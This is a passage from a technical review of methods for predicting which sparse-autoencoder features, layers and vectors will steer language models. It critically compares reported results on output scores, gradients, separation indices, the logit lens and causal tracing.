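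A feature's input score is high only if the tokens that activate it are also the tokens it promotes, so a feature can be easy to label and still score low. The tourism feature, for example, has a clear label but would probably score near zero. Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. This is evidence that what activates a feature differs from what it promotes, but it doesn't show that clearly labelled features steer badly.

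### The gain from filtering

Arad and colleagues then steered with each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how many of the feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens of output. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. Filtering by output score also helped among late-layer features alone, so its benefit didn't come only from favouring late layers. Because the test counts the same tokens that define the output score, it shows that an effect on the next token tends to last for a short passage, but not that the text expresses the concept in the feature's label.

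They tested that on *AxBench*, where a judge grades written answers for the concept, relevance and fluency:

| Features used on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, based on comparing their filtered results with the scores that Wu and colleagues published. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. They suggest that different test instructions or the judge might explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than those of Wu and colleagues.

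The order of averaging is another likely reason. Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the three grades for each answer, while Arad and colleagues first averaged each grade over a concept's five answers. Suppose one answer gets 2, 0 and 2, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each answer has a harmonic mean of 0, but the averaged grades are 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower score, so only the comparison within Arad and colleagues' own run is fair.

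The benchmark also pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering out a feature drops its concept instead of finding a better feature for it. A researcher who needs that concept learns that its labelled feature is a poor choice, but not which feature to use. Because the filtered average leaves out the dropped concepts, it isn't directly comparable with another method's average over all concepts.

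Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and found no overall benefit from the output score. They measured the average steering score while varying the share of concepts they kept. Their own filter used a language model to judge, from descriptions of both sides of a feature, whether the feature would steer. It did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. These figures combine all degrees of filtering, including mild filtering, so they don't rule out a benefit at strict thresholds like the one that worked best for Arad and colleagues.

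### Ninety autoencoders compared

Wang and colleagues asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they calculated the average interpretability score and the average *AxBench* steering score of the same 100 features.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419. If there are no ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

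Some of this agreement may come from sparsity. At a fixed level of sparsity, τ averaged only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero (−0.03 to 0.36). It was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 for those with about 520, though each figure comes from only 15 SAEs. The study compares whole SAEs, so it helps in choosing an SAE for steering, but it doesn't measure whether the better-labelled features within one SAE steer better.

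To choose features, Wang and colleagues proposed the change in token confidence. They amplified a feature on a neutral prompt and measured how far the probability of the model's most likely next token moved:

ΔC = −log p_top(amplified) + log p_top(unchanged)

If the top probability doubles, ΔC is −0.69. They favoured features with large changes in either direction. The measure doesn't refer to the concept, so it identifies features that strongly affect the output, whatever the effect.

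| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. The gains calculated from the averages in the table are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.52% might be an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs, which an SAE with a very low starting score can strongly affect.

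Both sets of figures probably overstate the advantage. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several subsets of features with large changes, some containing only a few features, tested how well each subset steered, and kept the best. The best of several random subsets would also tend to beat the average of all 100 features. They used the same number of features for the output score, but they had chosen that number because it suited the other measure.

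They also report that the correlation with interpretability disappears after selection (τ = −0.069, interval −0.202 to 0.067), but this second correlation uses a different outcome, the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score. It shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from selection. More interpretable SAEs may still steer better once the features are well chosen, because an SAE's final score is its original score multiplied by its improvement, and interpretability could still be related to the final score if it is related to the original one.

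### Why recorded activations can't settle the effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that no score based only on recorded activations and outputs can, in general, determine what an edit will do. Such scores include correlations, differences between class averages and probe weights.

Suppose a researcher has two prompts, whose activations at some layer are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and plans to steer by adding (0, 1). Three models might turn those activations into an output in different ways:

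| How later layers compute the output | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 1 after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First coordinate + 5 × second | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| First coordinate − 5 × second | 0 | 1 | −5 |

The researcher's records are identical for all three models, so every statistic computed from them is too. Yet steering has no effect on the output in one model, raises it in another and lowers it in the third. The prompts never varied the second coordinate, so they contain no information about its effect.

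The general version works the same way. Let F(x) be the output for activation x, and let v be a direction at right angles to every difference between the recorded activations. For any number t, the function

F_t(x) = F(x) + t v · (x − x₁)

equals F on every recorded prompt, because v · (x − x₁) is zero there. But adding εv to the activation changes F_t by εt more than it changes F, and t can be any number, positive or negative. Even the sign of the steering effect is therefore undetermined.

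Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but the activations from n prompts can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 prompts in each group. Typically, over 99.9% of a steering vector's length lay outside the directions in which a group's activations varied. With enough varied prompts, the activations could span every direction and this proof would no longer apply, although a statistic could still be misleading for other reasons.

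The proof concerns what recorded data can reveal, and a researcher who has the model's weights can do better. The gradient of the output gives the rate at which it responds to a small change in each coordinate. For an edit Δ(H) to the activations H, the predicted average effect is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where E is the average over prompts. Guo and colleagues call this the intervention attribution. It takes one backward pass through the model per prompt, and the result can then be multiplied by any feature's direction, so it scores every feature at once. By comparison, the output score took Arad and colleagues about six seconds per feature, or 27 hours of computing on one GPU for 16,384 features.

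### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

Guo and colleagues compared the attribution with a linear probe that predicts the output from a feature's score at the last token of the prompt. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average change in that score gives its prediction, ρ. The difference between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

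Each of their toy examples isolates one term:

| Term | Source of the error | Example | Probe, ρ | Gradient, α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The output responds along a curve, so the slope across prompts differs from the average slope at each prompt | The activation is −1 or 1, the output is its cube, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | The feature varies along with something else that affects the output, and the edit doesn't move both in the same way | Two coordinates are always equal, the output depends on the second, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
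| Edit-gradient covariance | The edit is larger on prompts where the model is more, or less, sensitive to it | The activation is 0 or 2, the output is a quarter of its square, and the edit sets the activation to zero | −0.5 | −1 |

The last term is zero for ordinary steering, which adds the same vector on every prompt. It matters for ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero and so makes a larger change on prompts where the feature is strongly active.

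The probe sometimes predicts better than the gradient. In the ablation example, the output falls by 1 on one prompt and doesn't change on the other, an average change of −0.5. The probe predicts this exactly, while the gradient is wrong by a factor of two because it describes small changes and this edit is large.

### Gradients and probes in four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and giving antonyms. They first selected features with FDFI, a statistical measure of importance based on recorded activations. When they steered with these features, the attribution was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's prediction. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term each had medians between 41% and 92% of the probe's prediction.

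One example of the problem is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives the answer "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the first-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

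This example is an illustration rather than a test, because Guo and colleagues set the rule for choosing it after seeing their overall results. The rule required a case where selection by gradient had beaten FDFI, and only one combination of model and task qualified. The 23rd-ranked feature also had much less effect on the other two prompts they show, raising the probability of "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for Lebanon and of "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for Italy. When they ablated ten features together on the Italian prompt, the gradient predicted an increase for both sets they tried, but the probability fell both times.

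The broader test used single-feature ablations on held-out prompts. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe's figures are below 50% because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero effect as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no effect from removing the many features that are active earlier in the prompt but never at that token.

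The gradient also did better on a fairer comparison, correlation with the actual effects, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.97 for the gradient and from −0.05 to 0.42 for the probe. Probes that read an average over all positions rarely missed an edit entirely, but their sign still differed from the gradient's for 16% to 54% of features.

The gradient's advantage in choosing a feature to steer with depends on the steering strength. Guo and colleagues counted how often each measure ranked the most responsive feature first across 28 combinations of model and task. Random choice would succeed in about 3.3 of them.

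| Size of the steering step | Gradient | Probe slope | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation of the feature's score | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 standard deviations | 19 | 2 | 3 |
| The feature's maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 × maximum activation | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 × maximum activation | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The perfect result for small steps is almost guaranteed, because a gradient is by definition the response to a very small change. At five times the maximum activation, the gradient was barely better than chance. Steering in free text can require steps of about this size. In three of Arad and colleagues' examples of features with high output scores, the best strengths were 1.6 to 6 times the largest feature activation in the prompt, which is similar to the maximum activation but not the same measure.

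Guo and colleagues also selected sets of up to ten features using some prompts and ablated them on others. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations, and than those chosen by class averages in 24. They had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23, but the interval for the average advantage over FDFI includes zero. Most of the average advantage came from Gemma-2-9B. A larger effect isn't necessarily more useful, because the selection rule counted increases and decreases equally.

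### From a supplied answer to a written one

All of these tests use teacher forcing to measure the log-probability of an answer that the researchers supplied, which is itself a proxy for what the model would write. In the "Turkish" example, none of the ablations changed the model's most likely answer. A behaviour such as sycophancy has no single correct answer to measure the probability of, and a gradient towards one chosen phrase may favour features that promote its wording. Guo and colleagues' results are strong evidence that gradients predict this log-probability better than activation statistics do, but they don't show which method would select better features for free text.

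In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) shortlisted features by their activations and then tested them on generated answers. From SAEs with 16,000 to 131,000 features, they kept the 300 whose activations differed most between safety-related prompts and neutral text. They removed those that barely changed the model's output when amplified, then looked for the lowest strength at which each remaining feature raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20, 88 of 100 features reached that target in Gemma-2-2B and 73 of 75 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 passed the output check and reached the target.

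The success rates might be this high because the two-stage selection works, or because many features would raise refusals if amplified enough. Steering with randomly chosen features would have distinguished these explanations, but Khan and colleagues didn't do this. They detected refusals by searching for keywords, and this method found only 57.5% of the refusals.

Khan and colleagues could partly predict the strength a feature would need from the SAE's weights alone. If a feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of c with another's, adding α times the first also moves the model by αc along the second. Features with many close neighbours might therefore need less strength, if those neighbours promote the same behaviour. The correlation between the closeness of a feature's neighbours and the strength it needed was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B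 and about −0.2 in Llama. They found no relationship at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where steering often made the text incoherent. This measure could help a researcher decide which strengths to try first, but it does not predict which behaviour a feature will produce.

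## Separation of activations and the logit lens as predictors

Guo and colleagues proved that recorded activations can't, in general, determine what an intervention will do. A score computed from them may still predict well in practice, and two such scores, neither of which requires generating steered answers, have predicted these effects better than probe accuracy or feature labels. The separation index measures how far apart the activations with and without a behaviour are along the steering vector. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the activations at an earlier layer and checks whether this already gives the right answer.

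### The separation index

Suppose a researcher has built a difference in means v at one layer. Let μ be the midpoint between the average activations with and without the behaviour. The position of any activation a along the vector is

κ(a) = 2 (a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

The factor of 2 puts the average with the behaviour at +1 and the average without it at −1. The separation index d′ divides the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within each group:

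d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½ (var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)))

Suppose three examples with the behaviour are at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and three without it are at −1.5, −1 and −0.5. Each group has a variance of 0.25, so d′ is 2/0.5, or 4. If every example were twice as far from its group's average, d′ would be 2.

If both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, a classifier that splits them at the midpoint is wrong with probability Φ(−d′/2). This is 16% when d′ is 2, 2.3% when it is 4, and close to zero when it is 6 or 10. d′ can therefore distinguish a layer with a value of 6 from one with a value of 10, which accuracy can't do. It also measures separation along the direction that the researcher will add, whereas a trained probe may find a direction that separates the groups well but steers the model poorly.

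The same examples both define the direction and test it, which inflates d′. If activations varied equally in 100 independent directions and the behaviour made no difference to them, 128 examples per group would still give a d′ of about √(2 × 100/128), or 1.25. The inflation can distort the ranking of layers, because the number of directions in which activations vary changes with depth.

### From 110 runs to 15

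Hundia and colleagues used d′ to choose which layers to steer for sycophancy, survival instinct, myopia, hallucination and corrigibility in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. With five steering strengths to test at each layer, steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes 5 runs, and trying the three layers with the highest d′ takes 15. Their full search of layers 10 to 31 takes 110. They used validation prompts to choose the strength and, when trying three layers, the best layer.

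In multiple choice, the median recovery was 83% with one layer and 97% with three. The single layer achieved the full improvement in 5 of the 15 combinations of behaviour and model, but less than 60% of it in 4. For hallucination in Llama, the share of answers showing the behaviour rose from 36% to 48% with one layer, 66% with three and 80% with the full search. The lowest recovery, −200% for sycophancy in Llama, reflects a difference of only a few answers. Out of 50 test questions, the model gave the sycophantic answer to 43 without steering, 41 when steered at the chosen layer and 44 when steered at the best layer.

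Hundia and colleagues compared d′ with the full search rather than with a random or fixed layer. In Llama and Qwen, the best layers were all between 11 and 18, except for sycophancy in Llama (layer 20), so always steering at a layer such as 14 might also have recovered much of the improvement. The results show that d′ finds good layers, but not how much better they are than a sensible default layer.

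### Three ways to build a vector for free text

A written answer has no single token that corresponds to the answer letter. Hundia and colleagues had each model write pairs of answers under opposite system prompts, such as one telling it to always agree with the user and one telling it to put accuracy first. They built vectors from the activations averaged over all tokens of the answer, from those at the answer's last token, and from those at the prompt's last token, just before the model began to write. The scores in the table are averaged over the 15 combinations of behaviour and model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

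| Source of the activations | Highest d′ | Median recovery, one layer | Median recovery, three layers | Average score, three layers | Average score, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the answer | Up to 6.9 | 89% | 100% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Last token of the prompt | 15.6 to 29.3 | 80% | 99% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the answer | Up to 4.0 | 33% | 90% | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Recovery compares each method only with its own best layer. Vectors from the prompt had slightly lower recovery than vectors from the whole answer, but their best layers scored higher, so they averaged a higher score when three layers were tried. Their d′ was several times as large, although their scores were only a little higher. In the prompt, the two groups of activations differ by an instruction that the model has just read, so they are easy to separate whatever the model goes on to write. Values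 of d′ are therefore hard to compare between methods of building a vector.

For vectors taken from the last token of the answer, median recovery was 90%, but even with three layers, recovery was below 50% in 6 of the 15 combinations, 4 of them in Qwen. For corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy in Qwen, d′ was highest at layers 24 to 30, while steering worked best at layers 14 to 18. For vectors averaged over the whole answer, the two lowest recoveries with three layers were about 50%, both for survival instinct.

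Each free-text score is an average over 32 test prompts. If scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average would have a standard error of about 0.05, so small gaps between layers are weak evidence of a real difference. The medians are steadier because they summarise 15 combinations. A single judge's scores determined both the choice of settings and the final results, so any systematic error in those scores would affect both.

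### Checking individual answers

Hundia and colleagues also used κ to predict whether steering had worked on a particular answer. They steered at the layer with the highest d′, ran the finished text through the unsteered model, and predicted that the answer showed the behaviour if κ was above zero. They scored these predictions with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

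In multiple choice, the correlation was at least 0.92 for myopia, corrigibility and hallucination, which had a maximum d′ of 5 to 10. For survival instinct and sycophancy, which had a maximum d′ of 1.7 to 2.5, the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.30. Overlap between the training groups doesn't fully explain such low correlations, because normal distributions with a d′ of 2 and equal numbers of each kind of answer would give about 0.68. The steered answers must have been less well separated than the training examples, perhaps partly because measuring d′ on the training examples inflates it.

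In free text, the correlation varied widely between behaviours, models and types of vector, so the sign of κ can't replace a judge. Separation can still identify a good layer when κ predicts single answers poorly. For survival instinct in multiple choice, the layer with the highest d′ recovered 75–100% of the improvement.

### Predicting the result from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues predicted individual free-text results more successfully, with a trained classifier and much more information. The classifier predicts whether steering will be too weak, successful, or so strong that the answer becomes incoherent, and it needs only the first six tokens of the steered answer. The researcher runs those tokens through the model again without the vector and compares the two sets of activations at several layers. The classifier's inputs include how far steering moved the activations and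 how closely that movement still followed the vector.

Fan and colleagues measured success by macro-F1, an average over the three outcomes that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. For difference-in-means vectors, the classifier scored about 0.80 on new prompts with familiar concepts and about 0.70 on 30 concepts that were not in its training data. A version given only the vector's length and strength scored 0.68 to 0.78 on familiar concepts but 0.52 to 0.64 on new ones. Much of the performance on familiar concepts therefore comes from learning which strengths usually work, while the activations help more with new concepts.

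The classifier can also speed up the search for a strength. Fan and colleagues used it to rank 45 strengths for each prompt, then generated full answers in that order until the judge accepted one or they had tried 20. This method found a successful answer about 98% as often as trying every strength, with about 11% of the generated tokens. It used about 40% as many tokens as a simpler search that tries strengths in ascending order and stops at the first success.

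These savings don't account for the compute used to train the classifier. Generating and labelling the training data took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs for each combination of model and vector type. The classifier also requires a steering layer chosen in advance, and d′ helps with that choice. The classifier would suit someone who needs to tune the strength for many concepts on one model.

### Does separation predict which behaviours are steerable?

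Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (first released as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), found no relationship between separation and steering success. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including pirate speech, double spacing, narcissism and imitating Marie Curie. Across behaviours, separation had a Pearson correlation of −0.045 and a Spearman correlation of −0.122 with the average trait score that a judge gave the steered answers. The 95% interval for the Pearson correlation is roughly −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong positive relationship for the measure they used.

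In contrast, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* reports strong correlations across 38 datasets and six models. Its measure is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference in means divided by the total variance within the two groups:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)

Here Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and tr sums the variances over all coordinates. The outcome is Tan and colleagues' measure of steerability, again on multiple-choice questions.

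| What the correlation compares | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours, after controlling for layer | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Layers, after controlling for behaviour | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The ratio predicted differences between behaviours at least as well as differences between layers, so the studies don't disagree simply because one compares behaviours and the other layers. They more likely disagree because Bas and Novak didn't divide by the spread. On the personality datasets for Llama 3.1 8B, the squared length of the vector alone had a Pearson correlation of −0.03 with steerability, and dividing it by the variance raised this to 0.70. But the Spearman correlation for length alone was 0.49, so the missing division probably isn't the whole explanation. Bas and Novak also describe their measure inconsistently, once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between trait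 scores. If they used trait scores, they didn't test the separation of activations.

The outcomes differ too. Bas and Novak measured the level of each trait in written answers, not the change from the unsteered model, so a behaviour the model already shows can score well even if steering has no effect. Many of their answers were also incoherent. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

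The multiple-choice correlations may be too high for a different reason, which is that the vectors kept their original lengths. Steerability is a slope per unit of strength, so if the response is linear, doubling a vector's length doubles its steerability. Length also raises the signal-to-noise ratio, so part of the correlation arises because both measures depend on length. For the Qwen and Gemma models, squared length alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability. Length matters much less when the researcher tunes the strength at each layer, as Hundia and colleagues did.

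An experiment with artificial data suggests why separation might help. When the true direction was known, the signal-to-noise ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched it. With n independent examples per group, the cosine similarity c between the estimated and true directions is given approximately by

c² = 1 / (1 + 1/(n × SNR))

With a ratio of 0.01, c is 0.71 for 100 examples and 0.95 for 1,000. If this were the only way separation helped, more data could make up for a low ratio. The formula describes how well the vector matches the true difference in activations, but not whether later layers respond to it.

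### A comparison with random layers

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, included the random baseline missing from the tests of d′. They steered five models on six personality tasks and measured the average probability of the "Yes" or "No" answer that matched the trait. One of their selection methods picked the layer with the highest discriminability, D = B/(B + W), where B is the variance between the groups along the steering direction and W the variance within them. For groups of equal size, D = d′²/(d′² + 4), so the two scores rank layers identically when computed from the same activations. (Nguyen and colleagues first rescaled each coordinate, so their ranking may differ from that of d′ on unscaled activations.)

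| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Highest discriminability | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 61.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.2% |

Discriminability beat a random layer on only two of the five models, and on Qwen 3B the layer it selected did worse than no steering. The results on Qwen 7B and 32B are weak evidence for or against it, because no method of choosing one layer improved on the unsteered model by even one point. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the strength at 1, which is the main difference from the more favourable tests. A layer with well-separated activations can need a different strength, which d′ does not measure. Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at every layer and left out the first ten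 layers, where steering rarely works well.

TopoSteer, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, scores a layer in almost the opposite way. It takes the difference between the two activations in each training pair and finds the shortest set of links that connects all the differences as points. The layer's score is the total length of the links, so layers where the differences vary more score higher. If the variation within each group grows by a factor σ while the averages stay fixed, TopoSteer's score grows by the same factor, but discriminability becomes B/(B + σ²W). When B equals W, doubling the variation doubles TopoSteer's score and cuts discriminability from 0.5 to 0.2.

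It isn't clear why more varied differences should make a layer better for steering, and Braun and colleagues' results on reliability suggest the opposite. Still, TopoSteer beat a randomly chosen layer on all five models. Nguyen and colleagues also report that it beat LayerNavigator, an earlier method that combines discriminability with the consistency of the differences, in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied in one. But that count matches the results of a TopoSteer variant that scales every difference to the same length. The main version won seven comparisons, tied one and lost seven.

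The variant's largest gains were on Qwen 3B. For conscientiousness, it reached 84.9% with layers 33 to 35, at the end of the network, while LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%. A vector added so late shifts the logits of "Yes" and "No" in about the same way on every question. The gain may therefore come from correcting a general preference for one of the two words, and that correction would not necessarily change what the model writes.

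### The logit lens

The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an earlier layer by the model's final matrix, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. It needs no training because the final matrix already exists. Billa turned it into a score for choosing concepts and layers. For prompts with a known one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", the score A(ℓ) is the share for which the correct token has the highest logit at layer ℓ.

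The logit lens should predict steering if later layers leave the added vector largely unchanged. The vector then changes the logits by roughly its product with the unembedding matrix, and steering works if this change raises the target token's logit relative to the others.

Billa built 25 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, using about 22 items per answer and the same four sentence templates for both answers. Billa then added a difference-in-means vector at each layer and measured the largest rise in the target token's probability. For up to 24 of these concepts, the Spearman correlation between this rise and the highest lens score at any layer was 0.86 to 0.91 across the five models tested. On concepts that differed in their number of answers and prompt format, the correlation was 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most behaviours that people want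 to steer differ in these ways.

### Concepts at the floor

Even the correlations for the controlled concepts depend partly on the concepts that fail completely. On Gemma-2-2B, 12 of the 24 concepts had a peak lens score below 0.1, and steering raised their target probabilities by at most 0.024. If 12 concepts tied at zero on both measures, and the other 12 scored higher on both but with no correlation between the measures, the Spearman correlation over all 24 would still be about 0.86.

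Leaving out concepts with a peak score below 0.1 tests whether the lens can also rank the concepts that have some chance of working:

| Model | All controlled concepts | Peak score above 0.1 | Concepts remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

The relationship is still strong in the Llama and Qwen models, though each figure comes from few concepts. In the other two models, the lens mainly separates concepts that can't be steered from those that might be. Even that can save a researcher from searching every layer for one that can't be steered.

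A high score is less reliable as a predictor of steering. On Gemma-2-2B, the distinction between odd and even numbers had a peak score of 0.265, but steering raised the target probability by only 0.006. Multiplying the steering vector by the unembedding matrix revealed the problem, as more than 13,000 tokens ranked above "odd". This check takes almost no compute and tests the vector itself.

### Choosing a layer with the lens

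Billa also compared layers on five less uniform tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, the lens score correlated with the steering effect at 0.72 to 0.87 across the 26 layers. But the lens score was zero at layers 0 to 15 for every task, and steering worked best near the final layer. Controlling for depth reduced the pooled correlation from 0.78 to 0.51. Depth may also explain some of the remaining correlation, because the control assumes a linear trend, whereas the lens score stays at zero and then rises sharply.

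A comparison with a fixed layer is easier to interpret. The table shows how much the target token's probability rose at the layer each method chose.

| Task | Best layer | Logit lens | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Changing a word | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | Not tested |
| Completing an analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | Not tested |
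| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the layer with the logit lens worked almost perfectly, but always using layer 24, the second-to-last, did nearly as well. The method also needed a rule excluding the last layer. When Billa allowed that layer, the method selected it for geography and achieved 0.1% of the best effect. The steering vectors for changing a word and for analogies are also poorly estimated, because their target groups had only four and three prompts respectively.

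The trained probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. The high accuracy may mean little, however. Billa describes the probe as separating two groups, presumably the prompts with the target answer and the rest. For sequences, only 10 of 433 prompts had the target answer, so a probe that always predicted "not the target" would be right 97.7% of the time. The result is a good reason not to choose layers by this kind of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the early layers held readable information that the model didn't use.

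### Behaviours without a single token

Billa measured the probability of one token and also generated some text. Steering Gemma-2-2B from London to Paris at layer 22 made it write that Big Ben is in "the heart of Paris". Steering at the middle layer changed nothing. The example shows that a change in one token can carry over to a sentence, but the target was still a single word.

Sycophancy and corrigibility have no single correct token, so the lens can't score them directly in written answers. Researchers could apply it to the answer letters in a multiple-choice test, but might then choose the wrong layers. On Billa's tasks, the lens score in Llama 3.1 8B stayed at zero for roughly the first 70% to 80% of the layers. Hundia and colleagues found that the best layers for steering the chat version of that model in multiple choice were all earlier, between 11 and 20 of 32. If the lens score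 rose equally late for answer letters, a researcher relying on it would have rejected all of those layers. A vector added in the middle of the network can affect the output through later layers, which the lens skips.

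## Causal tracing and teacher-forced success in choosing edits

Researchers who edit a model's weights must choose which layer to change and which editing method to use. They have often chosen the layer using causal tracing, which tests where a model carries a fact while it runs. They have mostly compared methods by teacher-forced success, which measures how well the edited model predicts each token of the new answer given the correct earlier tokens. Neither test requires the edited model to generate text.

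### Corrupting the prompt and restoring one activation

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022, together with an editing method called ROME. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
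2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt once more, but replace the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one. Let the later layers continue from there, and record the new probability of "Seattle".
4. Repeat step 3 for every token and layer.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

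tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

If restoring one activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.47, the effect would be 0.469/0.922, or about 0.51. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. Hase and colleagues restored five, and only the outputs of their feed-forward blocks, because earlier work had linked those blocks to factual knowledge. Tracing a ten-token prompt in a 28-layer model takes 280 runs but doesn't require generating any text.

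Researchers use these effects to choose which weights to edit, inferring that a layer stores a fact if restoring the layer's output lets the model recall the fact again. Averaged over many facts, tracing effects were largest in early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token. ROME therefore adjusts one feed-forward matrix, by default in layer 6 of the 28-layer GPT-J, so that the activation at the subject's last token leads to the new answer. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers.

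### 652 facts at nine layers

Individual facts could differ widely from the average. In GPT-J, tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If the inference were right, those facts would be harder to edit at layer 6.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, at each of nine layers in turn, and measured how far the probability p of the false answer rose:

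rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

For each fact and layer, they compared this score with the largest tracing effect at any token. At layer 6, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with a larger tracing effect there were slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers it was close to zero. They then used regressions to see how much of the variance in edit success each variable explained:

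| Variables in the regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, the tracing effect explained only another 0.1% of the variance.

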